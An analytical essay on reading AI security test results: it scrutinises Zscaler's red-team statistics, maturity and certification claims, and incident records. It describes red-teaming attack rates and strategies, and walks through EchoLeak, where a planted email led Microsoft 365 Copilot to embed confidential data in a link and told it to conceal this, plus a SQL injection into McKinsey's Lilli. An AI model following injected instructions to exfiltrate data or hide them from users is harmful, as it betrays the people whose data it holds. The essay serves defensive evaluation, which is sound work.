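Test results carry over best when the test resembles the application. The shop's assistant calls tools and reads text from strangers, as the agents in the hidden-instruction competition did. In the scenarios with tools, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shop could reasonably have used that gap to choose between the two models, but should not have expected either rate in its own system.

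A single score for a model can be badly misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers got through 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when it operated a computer through the screen. Safeguards around the model reduced this to 57.1%. The newer Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a large improvement, but by the rule of three it is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios, and it doesn't show how the model would do in a different kind of application. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports uneven results for OpenAI's models too, with low failure rates when users typed the attack and higher ones when it arrived through tools or outside content.

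Results from tests of dangerous knowledge are the least applicable to a system such as a shop's customer service agent. A model that resists requests about biological weapons for seven hours may have a separate filter that checks only for that subject and would not block a customer's request for a refund on someone else's order. For the shop, Scale's and AISI's results are mainly evidence of how much care the developer takes.

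An application can also be more or less secure than its model. OpenAI's jailbreak results don't reflect the safeguards in its products, and a refund tool that can pay only the buyer would stop some attacks that competitions count as successes. But the fault at Asana would have occurred even if the model had a perfect score on injection tests.

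## A worked reading of the 16-minute result

Zscaler's 16-minute figure comes from a case study on pages 34 to 37 of its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report*. Most of the rest of the report covers traffic between Zscaler's customers and AI services such as ChatGPT. The case study includes enough numbers for readers to check them against one another, and some of them don't support Zscaler's conclusions.

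### The published figures

Zscaler ran more than 222,000 attacks on AI systems in more than 25 companies' environments. These are its main results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to first critical failure | 16 minutes |
| Time within which 90% of systems had failed | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| Fastest failure | 1 second |
| Systems with at least one critical vulnerability | 100% |
| Enterprises in which the first test found a critical vulnerability | 72% |

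Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AIセキュリティレポート* (2026), the Japanese edition on the company's site, has the same figures but calls the 16 minutes an average. The English version calls it a median, which is more plausible. If half the systems failed within 16 minutes and a tenth lasted longer than 87, the average was probably well above 16.

Zscaler writes that about 199,000 of the attacks completed successfully without error. This must mean that the scanner ran them and got a result, not that 90% of the attacks worked, because even the worst category in the case study has a failure rate of only 49%. The remaining 23,000 or so ended in errors. Zscaler doesn't say whether a reply that the customer's own filter blocked counts as an error. If it does, the results leave out some of the times a defence worked.

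### What failed

Zscaler lists the ten probes with the highest failure rates.

| Probe | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Bias | 49% |
| Off-topic answers | 47% |
| Manipulation | 45% |
| Competitor check | 45% |
| Intentional misuse | 44% |
| Q&A | 44% |
| URL check | 43% |
| URL check, one shot | 36% |
| Privacy violation | 33% |
| Phishing | 30% |

Three of the top four are bias, off-topic answers and remarks about competitors. These would include the two findings that ranked lowest on the online shop's repair list. The failures a security team would worry about most, privacy violations and phishing, come last. Zscaler advertises more than 25 prebuilt probes, so the list leaves out the ones on which the systems did best.

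The percentages are probably shares of attempts, since Zscaler counts attempts in a related chart, but the table doesn't define them. They could instead be shares of probe runs with at least one failure. In that case, if each run made 400 independent attempts and a third of the runs contained a privacy failure, the failure rate per attempt would be only about 0.1%.

Another chart groups the failures by risk domain and counts them in "pairs". Security issues appear in 64 pairs (67.3684%), safety issues in 61, business alignment issues in 57, hallucination and trust issues in 40, and failures in customers' own tests in 18. Dividing 64 by 0.673684 gives a total of 95 pairs, and the other four rows give the same total. Zscaler doesn't say what a pair is. It might be a combination of a company and an application, or of an application and a scan.

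Every row's rate is calculated from the same total of 95 pairs, including the row for customers' own tests. Most customers may not have written any. If only 20 of the pairs had such tests, the 18 failures would be a rate of 90%, not the published 19%.

The case study doesn't define "critical". Zscaler says every system had a critical vulnerability, but the chart shows no security issue in 31 of the 95 pairs. If each pair is one AI system, the critical vulnerabilities in those 31 systems would have to be in another domain, such as safety or business alignment. Under Microsoft's severity rules, many such failures would get no security rating.

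Zscaler sorts the successful attacks into four groups, and some of the labels sound more alarming than the failures they cover. Its "prompt injection and manipulation" group includes off-topic prompts and unstable answers. Its "RAG poisoning" group includes hallucination and imprecise retrieval. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents, and poisoning usually means that someone has planted hostile text in those documents, as in the shop's fake product review. An assistant that misreads a genuine returns policy has a different fault, which needs a different repair.

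### At least one failure in 8,000 attempts

Dividing 199,000 attempts among 25 environments gives about 8,000 each, the same size as the shop's scan. With that many attempts, at least one failure is weak evidence of poor security. If every system failed critically on just one attempt in 2,200, there would still be an even chance that all 25 failed at least once, and Zscaler could report the same 100%.

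Zscaler's sample is too small to support its conclusion that critical failures are a universal feature of enterprise AI systems today. By the rule of three, 25 failures out of 25 are compatible with up to about 12% of similar systems surviving a scan of this kind. If the sample was 95 systems, the limit falls to about 3%. Both limits assume that Zscaler's customers resemble other companies.

However, the failure table makes it unlikely that these systems were highly resistant in general. If the percentages are shares of attempts, the systems broke a rule in almost half of the attempts in the worst categories. Sending thousands of messages could explain the 100% even if failures were rare, but it can't explain a failure rate of 45%.

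### How often did critical failures occur?

If a scanner starts with a probe that succeeds 45% of the time, it has a 95% chance of recording a failure within five attempts, which should take seconds or a few minutes at most. The median time to the first critical failure was much longer, at 16 minutes, which suggests that the scanners usually recorded many ordinary failures before it.

The formula for the median time gives the critical failure rate that 16 minutes would imply at different speeds.

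| Attempts per minute | Attempts in 16 minutes | Implied critical failures per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 12 | 192 | 0.36% |
| 60 | 960 | 0.07% |
| 267 | 4,272 | 0.016% |

Zscaler doesn't publish the speed, so the true rate could be in any of these rows, and the highest rate is about 260 times the lowest. Even the highest is well below the 30% to 49% in the failure table. That table can't show what went wrong in the sixteenth minute, because most of the failures in it were probably not critical.

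At 60 attempts a minute, a critical failure rate of 0.07% would also give about a 93% chance that all 25 systems failed within 8,000 attempts each. So the two most quoted results, 16 minutes and 100%, are what one would expect if the systems failed critically about once in 1,400 attempts, or if they were much weaker and the scanner was slower.

False alarms alone could produce the same median. If a grader wrongly called one attempt in 1,400 critical, a scan at this speed would take a median of 16 minutes to report a critical failure in a system that had none. Most graders make mistakes far more often than that. Zscaler may have had people confirm the critical findings or used a stricter test for them, but it doesn't describe any such check.

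The calculation assumes a constant failure rate. If the scanners ran their probes in a fixed order, the first critical failure may have come at 16 minutes because that is when a particular probe started.

The one-second failure is the least informative result. It is the fastest failure across all the systems, and the fastest time tends to drop as a company tests more systems. The system almost certainly failed on one of the scanner's first few messages. Zscaler gives no transcript, so the failure could have been anything from a leaked customer record to a false alarm.

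### What "the first test" can mean

The 72% matches 18 of 25 enterprises. With so few enterprises, the true share among similar companies could be between about 52% and 86%.

If "the first test" meant a single message, at least 18 of the 25 enterprises would have failed within seconds, and the median would be a few seconds. The median was 16 minutes, so a "test" must be longer than one message.

This argument has a gap, because the 72% is a share of companies and the 16 minutes is a median across systems. If the companies had 95 systems in total and only one system in each company failed on its first message, the median across all 95 could still be 16 minutes. But two other details make the single-message reading unlikely. Single-message attacks had a failure rate of 60%, the highest of any strategy, and that includes failures of every severity. Zscaler also says that one prompt was enough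 to cause a serious problem in "several" cases, which would be an odd way to describe 18 of 25 companies.

A test was therefore probably a whole probe or a whole scan. If it was a scan, 28% of the enterprises had no critical finding in their first scan and failed a later one. Zscaler's statement that most organisations fail immediately, without hours of testing, would then be wrong for that 28%.

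It would also make the time to first failure ambiguous. Suppose a company's system passes a two-hour scan on Monday and fails ten minutes into another on Thursday. Its time to first failure could be ten minutes, or two hours and ten minutes. If Zscaler timed only the scans that systems failed, it left out the time they spent passing earlier scans, and the published median is too short.

### The spread between systems

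If all the systems had the same constant failure rate and the scanner ran at the same speed, the time by which 90% had failed would be about 3.3 times the median:

$$
\frac{t_{90}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2} \approx 3.3 .
$$

If every system had the same constant chance of failing each minute, a median of 16 minutes would mean that 90% failed within 53 minutes. Reaching 90% actually took 87 minutes, so some systems lasted longer than this assumption implies.

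The differences between systems need not have been large. If half the systems had a median of about 8 minutes and the other half about 37, the combined results would match both of Zscaler's published times. The average would then be about 33 minutes, twice the average given in the Japanese edition.

The gap could be partly due to chance. If the systems were all identical, a sample of 25 would still show a ratio of at least 5.4 somewhat less than 10% of the time, though a sample of 95 almost never would.

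Even a real difference in time to first failure may have nothing to do with security. A slower assistant takes longer to fail under the same attacks, so the shop could lengthen its own time by switching to a slower model. Customers may also have chosen different probes.

### Did single messages work best?

Zscaler reports that the simplest attacks were the most effective. Systems failed against 60% of one-shot attacks, which consist of a single message, compared with 52% for Tree of Attack, 46% for Crescendo and 25% for One-Shot With Retry.

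The chart behind this claim gives the same sample size, n=135,443, for all eight bars. That can't be right, because eight separate samples of that size would contain more than a million attacks, and Zscaler ran about 222,000. The number is probably the total for the whole chart, which would mean that Zscaler hasn't published the sample size for each strategy. Zscaler also says that one-shot attacks had the largest sample, which may be true but can't be checked from the chart. It doesn't explain why roughly 64,000 completed attacks are missing from this total.

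The low figure for One-Shot With Retry could result from counting success per attempt rather than per goal. An attacker who can retry should achieve at least as many goals as one who can't, but each failed retry lowers the success rate per attempt. Suppose that 60 of 100 goals are always achieved on the first attempt and the other 40 never are. A one-shot scan makes 100 attempts and has a success rate of 60%. A scan that allows five attempts per goal makes 60 attempts on the first group and 200 on the second, so it achieves the same 60 goals with a success rate of only 23% per attempt. This would come close to both of Zscaler's figures even if the two strategies were equally effective.

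Zscaler's finding also conflicts with Cisco's test, in which conversations worked better than single messages on most models. Both results could be correct for their own data if conversations and single messages were tested with different mixes of probes. In this invented example, conversations work better on both kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Share of single-message attacks | Their success rate | Share of conversations | Their success rate |
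|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic questions | 85% | 70% | 25% | 80% |
| Requests for harmful help | 15% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| All requests | 100% | 60% | 100% | 35% |

Single messages appear much more effective overall because most of them asked for something easy. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. A scanner could easily produce such a mix, since one question is enough to test whether an assistant will discuss a competitor, while testers are more likely to use long conversations for requests it normally refuses.

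One pair of rows in the failure table seems to compare strategies within a single probe. The URL check failed 43% of the time, and its one-shot version 36%. Zscaler doesn't explain how the two versions differ, so this is weak evidence for Cisco's result.

The chart of variations has a similar weakness. Zscaler concludes that attackers succeed by changing the format, language or structure of a request, but it publishes no comparison of the same requests with and without each change, which it would need to show this. The chart also includes any variation with at least 50 attempts, and a rate from 50 attempts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise to support a detailed ranking.

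### What Zscaler leaves out

The case study does not report the scanner's speed, the order of its probes, the grader's accuracy, or several facts about the targets.

Zscaler doesn't explain how it chose the companies, which may have been customers of its scanner. Companies that pay for such a scan might take security more seriously than most, which would make the results more worrying. But they might also scan early versions to find faults before release, which would make the results less worrying. The case study doesn't say whether the scans attacked live systems or test copies.

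Zscaler also doesn't name the models, give the dates of the tests, or say whether the attacking model had read the system instructions. The report appeared in January 2026, so the systems must have used models from 2025 or earlier, and several developers have published much better results since then.

The report's methodology section covers only the traffic data, which consists of 989.3 billion transactions between companies and AI services during 2025. Zscaler's press release (2026) adds that about 9,000 organisations generated them. This traffic doesn't show whether an assistant resists attack. A reader who sees "nearly one trillion transactions" at the top of an article and "16 minutes" further down could easily think the 16-minute figure came from those transactions.

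Zscaler has a commercial reason to present the results dramatically. It sells the scanner that found the failures and filters that it says will block such attacks. The case study ends by recommending continuous testing and controls on running systems, and the report's product pages offer both. According to the press release's subtitle, rapid AI adoption has created a security gap that requires organisations "to adopt an AI security platform built on Zero Trust". Zero trust, Zscaler's main business, is an approach that checks every user and connection, including those inside the company's network.

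Zscaler chose to publish its most alarming numbers, though that doesn't mean it invented them. "Median of 16 minutes" is a better headline than "28% of companies passed their first test", but the second may be just as true.

### The case for taking the result seriously

Zscaler's data have an advantage over most public tests because they come from AI systems that 25 companies had built for their own use. Such systems may include instructions, filters and company documents, and few outsiders have access to even one. Gray Swan's competitions used simulated tools, and Cisco and Scale AI attacked models without an application around them. Some of Zscaler's probes also tested rules that the makers of a public benchmark could not have known, such as which rivals the assistant must not discuss.

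The failure rates are high enough to remain a concern even if the grader makes many mistakes. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real failures. If it also wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, the published 33% for privacy violations would be about right. Noumi and colleagues assumed a 30% false-positive rate for simple text matching. At that rate, the true failure rate would be 5% for privacy violations and still 32% for bias. Even a 5% success rate in obtaining private data would be a serious problem for any company that holds customer records. The phishing result is less certain, because a 30% false-positive rate could account for all of its reported 30%.

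Gray Swan's competitions and the UK AI Security Institute's tests also support the claim that nearly every AI system can be broken. They used different targets, attackers and definitions of success, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a repeat of Zscaler's scan would be. That agreement doesn't extend to speed, because the institute's testers needed hours to break some models.

Zscaler also observes that serious failures often happen in ordinary interactions, without a sophisticated attack. This is probably its most useful point for a company like the shop. If an assistant gives biased or unreliable answers to plain questions, honest customers will get those answers too, and whether the failure counts as "critical" makes no difference to them.

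A broad scan would therefore probably find failures in almost any company's assistant, including some that matter. The case study is much weaker evidence that the 16-minute figure measures how secure these systems are.

### From failed chatbots to breached companies

The result became more dramatic as people repeated it, starting with Zscaler itself. The case study describes AI systems failing tests, but the key findings at the front of the same report say that attackers could break into most of the systems in 16 minutes. The press release says that 90% of systems were "compromised", and its heading for the results calls the systems "Vulnerable to Breach at Machine Speed".

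Security teams normally use "compromised" to mean that an attacker has gained control of a system or access to its data. Some of the failures may have been of that kind, but an assistant that praises a competitor's product has not been compromised in this sense.

The press release then quotes Deepen Desai, Zscaler's head of security, who says that an intrusion can now move from discovery to data theft in minutes when attackers use AI. This is easy to confuse with the adjacent case study, which is about attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use AI. The first version of the release, which Zscaler (2026) distributed on 27 January, also claimed that AI traffic had grown by 91%. In February the company corrected this to 83% but did not change the claims about compromised systems.

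CIO Dive gave one of the more careful news accounts, reporting that the failures included biased and off-topic answers. TechRadar's *How secure is your business really?* said that "many businesses can be breached in less than two hours" and could then lose their data within minutes. The case study supports neither claim, because Zscaler timed failures of AI systems and did not report how long it would take to break into a business.

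Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%* reported critical vulnerabilities in all the AI systems and applications that Zscaler "observed". Zscaler observed traffic to more than 3,400 applications, but the red-team result covers only the systems in about 25 environments. The Japanese news site @IT's *「9割が90分以内、最速は1秒」 企業AIシステム侵害の絶望的なスピード感* (2026) introduced the result as showing how quickly attackers break into companies' AI systems, but later explains that Zscaler's own team did the testing. TechNewsWorld's *AI Rapidly Rendering Cyber Defenses Obsolete* presented the whole report as a warning that AI-driven attacks already outpace defences.

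Zscaler encouraged this reading too. In a briefing for executives in Australia and New Zealand, it wrote that controls designed for human reaction times can't stop AI-driven attacks, and cited the 16-minute result in the next sentence as if it were evidence.

By July, both the attacker and the target had changed. *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Zscaler had spent 90 days using advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI to assess dozens of real company environments. In this account, the median time to the first critical security failure was 16 minutes, and 90% of environments failed in under 90 minutes. This time the weaknesses were unpatched servers and exposed VPN appliances, which let employees connect to a company's network from outside.

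These are the January figures, attributed to a different project. Zscaler's *Frontier AI Readiness Report* (2026) describes an assessment of hundreds of companies in the first half of 2026. Zscaler scored each company out of 100 on criteria such as how much of its network was visible from the internet and how it had configured its security controls. The average score was 37. This kind of assessment wouldn't normally produce a time to first failure.

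Zscaler also says in the readiness report that it did not apply the advanced models to its customers' environments. It tried them on its own infrastructure and used what it learned to design the assessment. An "Opus engine" did check and rank the weaknesses found at customers, but that is very different from letting a model break in. Desai (2026), in *ThreatLabz 2026 Report*, repeats that Zscaler used the models only in simulations and on its own data. He says the project began about three months before his 7 August post, so it started well after the 16-minute figure was published, and he gives no time to first failure. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are Collapsing The Exploit Window, Zscaler Warns*, also describes the 90 days as a test of Zscaler's own environment.

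Someone other than Underhill may have mixed up the two projects. Zscaler says on the page for its webinar *90 Days With Frontier AI* that its team ran assessments at dozens of leading enterprises "operating the same way an adversary would". Someone who read that page alongside the January report could easily conclude that AI models had broken into those enterprises in 16 minutes. It is much more likely that someone reused the old figures than that a second test happened to produce the same median and the same 90%.

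The two versions also imply different fixes. Underhill recommends reducing internet exposure and strengthening identity controls, which is sensible advice for protecting a network. But a shop could follow it, for example by replacing its VPN appliance, and still have an assistant that gives one customer another customer's address.

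## Weighing scan results against claims of a mature deployment

Zscaler warns that critical risk is present "even in mature environments," but its case study includes no measure of maturity, which weakens the warning. Zscaler doesn't say how many of the companies were mature, who judged them so, or whether the mature ones did better than the rest.

To support the claim, Zscaler would have had to score the companies for maturity before scanning them and then compare the groups. The rate of confirmed data leaks might have shown whether maturity helped, but the number of failed systems could not, since they all failed. A later Zscaler assessment comes closer to such a test. According to Underhill, companies with stronger zero-trust designs and continuous monitoring were much more resilient. However, Zscaler sells such products, and the result may be partly circular because it scored companies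 partly on how they had configured their security controls.

A company that calls its deployment mature could mean that it has governance in place, that the system has run for a long time, or that the system has resisted attacks, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Meaning of "mature" | Evidence for it | What a scan can contradict | What a scan cannot contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
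| Governance in place | Named owners, written policies, risk assessments, audits | That a particular control works | That the owners and policies exist |
| A long operating record | Logs, incident reports, reviewed conversations | That no incidents means no weaknesses | That ordinary customers get good answers |
| Resistance shown under attack | Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises, with retests | The claim itself, for the attacks it used | Resistance to attacks it did not try |

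Vendors also use "maturity" to mean how far a company has adopted AI. Casey of F5, which sells AI security testing, describes four categories of maturity in *You can’t firewall a conversation*, ranging from employees using ChatGPT to agents that act for users. On this scale, the online shop became more mature when it gave its assistant a refund tool, even though the tool did nothing to improve security and gave attackers more to target. If Zscaler meant maturity in this sense, we should expect failures in mature environments.

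### What governance evidence covers

The main certifiable standard for AI governance is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, risk assessments and controls a company uses to run its AI. Rodriguez calls the standard "a management system standard, not a technical spec" in *ISO 42001*. An auditor visiting the shop would ask who is responsible for the assistant, which risks the shop has identified, how it decided to handle each one, and whether it keeps records.

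The certificate is stronger evidence than a company's own claim because a certification body audits the company before issuing it. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) summarises a companion standard that tells these bodies how to choose an audit team and how long an audit should take. The standard also covers follow-up audits and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates.

But a company can meet ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone having seriously tried to break its assistant. HITRUST, which sells a more prescriptive certification, points out that the standard does not go deep into cybersecurity or any other single area. Savard (2025, *AI Security and Pentesting Requirements*) says the standard does not require a penetration test by name, but that auditors expect technical evidence that safeguards work. Savard's company sells penetration tests and so benefits from that expectation, but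 the claim sounds right. If the shop lists leaked addresses as a risk and the order tool's permission check as the control, a careful auditor will ask how the shop knows the check works. The auditor might still accept weak evidence, such as twenty failed requests for another customer's address, which would be compatible with a success rate as high as about 14%.

The certificate may not cover the system in question. BSI, a standards body that also certifies companies, says the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 management system defines which AI systems, components and roles it includes. So a certificate that covers only the software that forecasts the shop's kettle sales is no evidence about its customer-service assistant.

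Companies also commonly cite the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST describes as a way to manage AI risks to individuals, organisations and society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the framework has no internationally accepted certification. A company that says it "follows the NIST framework" is therefore usually reporting its own assessment.

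NIST has been drafting more specific security guidance, the *Cyber AI Profile*, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI. KPMG (2026) describes the preliminary draft as voluntary and designed for use alongside the risk framework. NIST was still collecting material for the next version at a workshop in January 2026, and public comments on the draft closed at the end of that month, so a company that advertised its alignment with the profile that winter was claiming alignment with a draft.

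Maturity models grade a company's practices instead of certifying them. OWASP's *AI Maturity Assessment* adapts an older model for software security. According to Tripwire, a security company, it has three levels in each domain, and the domains include governance, privacy, verification and operations. A company can fill in a short questionnaire or undergo an audit of the evidence, so the same level can rest on very different amounts of proof. An average would also hide a low score in verification, which includes testing and matters most here. A company that reached the top level in seven of the eight domains but only the lowest in verification would average 2.75 out of 3.

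OWASP published another model, for AI agents, in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026), it compares the kind of agent a company runs with the quality of the company's governance. It sets out six kinds of agent, from tools that employees adopt without permission to custom agents built in-house, and four levels of governance, numbered 0 to 3. "Occasional red-teaming" appears in the description of Level 1, "Experimentation without guardrails", so an annual scan alone would not take the shop past that level. Level 2 adds a named owner and compulsory human involvement in high-impact decisions. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring and a way to stop the agent. In the magazine's summary, none of the levels requires the agent to resist any particular share of attacks.

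The model's advice is still useful. When governance falls short of what the agent can do, the company should either add controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough. It can cut permissions without waiting for a scan.

Governance evidence is most useful for predicting what happens after a scan. Suppose scans of two shops' assistants give the same result: both leak addresses. One shop has an employee who is responsible for the assistant and can switch off the order tool that afternoon, while the other spends three weeks finding out who maintains it. OWASP has a separate *AI Testing Guide* for testing the systems themselves, and a company that cites only a maturity score should expect questions about testing.

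### How many companies test before deployment

Surveys suggest that more companies now check the security of their AI tools, but give little detail about how they do it. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that 64% of organisations assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of the 2026 respondents, 40% said they review the tools periodically, 24% said they assess them once, and about a third had no process.

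The question was whether the organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools". A company could truthfully say yes whether it emailed its supplier a questionnaire or paid specialists to attack its assistant for a month. The 64% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of respondents' organisations that run adversarial tests before deployment, and the true share could be far lower.

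The sample was 804 people in 92 countries, according to AB magazine, an accountancy publication. They included executives, academics and public-sector security leaders. The respondents were not a random sample of the world's companies, so a change in who answered could account for some of the 27-point rise. Chance alone could not explain it, because a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three points.

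Vendors' figures tend to be higher. Casey writes that 94% of heads of security are now prioritising tests of their AI systems and that 75% report AI security incidents, but names no source for either figure. The 94% may also include some who have not yet run any tests.

*AI Security Testing Is the Maturity Milestone for Modern Organizations*, an article by HackerOne, calls testing "the signal of AI maturity". HackerOne sells testing, and testing alone does not show maturity, since a company can test every month and fail every time. But vendors are right that policies and training cannot show how a system behaves under attack. Casey describes a global bank that had more than 50 planned uses for AI and could not release any of them because it could not prove to its own auditors that they were safe. Red teaming gave the bank evidence of where data could leak and where controls broke down. Casey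 doesn't name the bank, so readers cannot check the story, but it shows how a test can support a claim of maturity as well as damage one.

### A record without incidents

Suppose the shop's assistant has run for a year without a recorded security incident. That record depends on how many people seriously attacked it and how many successful attacks the shop would have noticed, as well as on how well it resists. If $n$ serious attempts each succeed with probability $p$, and the shop notices a success with probability $d$, then, for independent attempts,

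$$
P(\text{no recorded incident}) = (1-pd)^n .
$$

The table uses illustrative numbers for a weak assistant, on which one serious attempt in ten succeeds.

| Serious attempts in the year | Chance of a clean record if the shop notices 2% of successes | Chance if it notices 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 99% | 62% |
| 50 | 90% | under 1% |

A clean record is strong evidence only in the bottom right-hand cell, where many people attacked and the shop was watching closely. Most companies don't know which cell they are in. They can learn something about $d$ by having a tester, with management's permission, send a few successful attacks without the usual scan tag and seeing whether the security team reacts.

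An operating record is much better evidence about ordinary use than a scan is. If the shop reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from the past month and finds no invented returns policies, the true rate among its customers was probably below 0.1%. A scan can't provide that figure, because its messages are not a sample of what customers write. A deployer can therefore fairly cite a year of satisfied customers in response to a scan that found off-topic replies, but not in response to one that found a leaked address.

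### How much a finding should change the assessment

Imagine that a security team thinks there is a 50% chance that the shop's assistant is fragile and a 50% chance that it is robust. How much should a scan result change its mind? Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the result by how much more likely the result is for a fragile system than for a robust one:

$$
\frac{P(\text{fragile}\mid E)}{P(\text{robust}\mid E)}
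= \frac{P(\text{fragile})}{P(\text{robust})}
\times
\frac{P(E\mid\text{fragile})}{P(E\mid\text{robust})} .
$$

Here $E$ is the result. All the probabilities below are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

| Result | Chance if robust | Chance if fragile | Suspicion of fragility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some critical finding in a full scan | 95% | 100% | 51% |
| A confirmed data leak within 100 attempts | 5% | 80% | 94% |
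| No data leak within 100 attempts | 95% | 20% | 17% |

Nearly every system produces a critical finding, so getting one barely changes the team's view of whether the deployment is mature. The early leak is 16 times as likely from a fragile assistant as from a mature one, so it changes that view almost completely.

A leak is weaker evidence of fragility when the scan made more attempts. If attempts are independent, the leak figures imply that the robust assistant leaks about once in 1,950 attempts and the fragile one about once in 63. In a scan of 8,000 attempts, even the robust assistant would have a 98% chance of leaking at least once. A report that mentions only "a data leak during the scan" should therefore raise the suspicion that the assistant is fragile from 50% to just over 50%, even if the leak is identical to one found in a shorter scan.

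The word "confirmed" matters just as much, because graders often raise false alarms. The team learns almost nothing from a reported leak until someone has checked that the leaked address belongs to the test customer.

The same calculation can include a certificate. Suppose 60% of robust systems belong to companies with one, compared with 40% of fragile systems. The certificate then lowers the estimated probability that the system is fragile from 50% to 40%, but a confirmed early leak raises it to 91%, so the certificate is not enough to offset the leak. The team should also avoid treating five leaks through the same faulty order tool as five independent reasons to think the whole assistant is fragile.

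Sceptics are right to discount a dramatic median from a company that sells the fix, but they can accept all of this without trusting any vendor. When a scanner produces an address that the shop itself planted, the address has leaked, whatever the vendor's motives. The shop should repair the leak even if it concludes that the assistant is otherwise robust, because good average performance does not help the customer whose address leaks.

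### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Two cases show that a product with a long record and a capable owner can still have a serious flaw, and that a typical scan could easily miss it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office software. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal confidential data by sending an employee an email.

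The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, retrieval could add both the email and internal documents to the text the model received. Instructions in the email made the model put confidential details into a link in its reply. The employee's software automatically followed that link to display the reply, which sent the details to the attacker.

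Several safeguards had to fail for this to work. A filter for hostile instructions missed the email because it read like an ordinary business message. Another filter removed outside links from replies but did not recognise the format of this link. The software also blocked requests to unknown websites, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft service that would forward them.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) reports that Microsoft said it had fixed the problem before any customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. This is only partly reassuring, because the attack was designed to escape the employee's notice, with an instruction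 in the email telling Copilot not to mention it.

A scanner that sends messages and grades replies would not have found EchoLeak, because the attacker had no access to Copilot's chat window and the damage happened in a network request. A scan with planted emails might have shown that the model followed instructions from a stranger, but a reviewer could easily have ranked that finding low because Microsoft's other safeguards were supposed to stop anything from leaving. To see the whole attack, the tester would have needed to plant a secret, use the real Outlook or Teams software, record all outgoing traffic and find a way past each safeguard. Goldman reports that Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

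The flaw lay in both the model and the software around it. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, blamed the design of AI agents, which use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and said that Microsoft's defences failed because AI is so unpredictable. His first point agrees with how the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains prompt injection. The second is less convincing, because two of the failed safeguards were ordinary rules about links and websites, which behave the same way every time. Aim also sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits when the problem seems to extend beyond Copilot.

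Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside emails only when the employee asks for them. That would have kept the hostile email away from the confidential documents, but some useful answers would have been lost. They also include a table of which defences would have stopped each step. The table is a reasoned estimate, since they worked only from public information and ran no experiments, although one sentence about it refers to "our tests".

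Microsoft needed about five months to fix EchoLeak. It tried a repair in April 2025 and found more problems in May. Another Copilot flaw that could disclose information followed in August, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) rates it at 8.2. The entry doesn't explain how that flaw worked, so it may have had little in common with EchoLeak. Still, a buyer who heard in June that Microsoft had repaired Copilot could not conclude that it had no other flaws that could disclose information.

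### McKinsey's Lilli

The consultancy McKinsey launched Lilli, an internal assistant, in 2023, and employees send it more than 500,000 prompts a month. The security start-up CodeWall says in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that on 28 February 2026 its AI agent gained full access to Lilli's database within two hours. The agent started with no password and no inside knowledge.

Lilli's software accepted requests at more than 200 endpoints, and 22 of them did not require a login. One of the 22 had a SQL injection flaw. McKinsey's developers had safely parameterised the values in each request, but they had put the field names directly into the SQL command. By CodeWall's count, the database held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. It also held Lilli's system instructions, which the agent had permission to change.

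McKinsey told The Stack, a technology news site, that it fixed the problem within hours and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. Both accounts may be true, because CodeWall's totals cover everything someone could have reached, while McKinsey's statement is about actual access. CodeWall says it took only what it needed to confirm the flaws.

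No outsider can verify the totals. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs, so the public record supports the general account of the attack but not every number. CodeWall was also looking for customers, and its post ends with an invitation to get in touch. However, its founder, Paul Price, says McKinsey's team read and amended the post before publication, which makes a wholly invented story unlikely.

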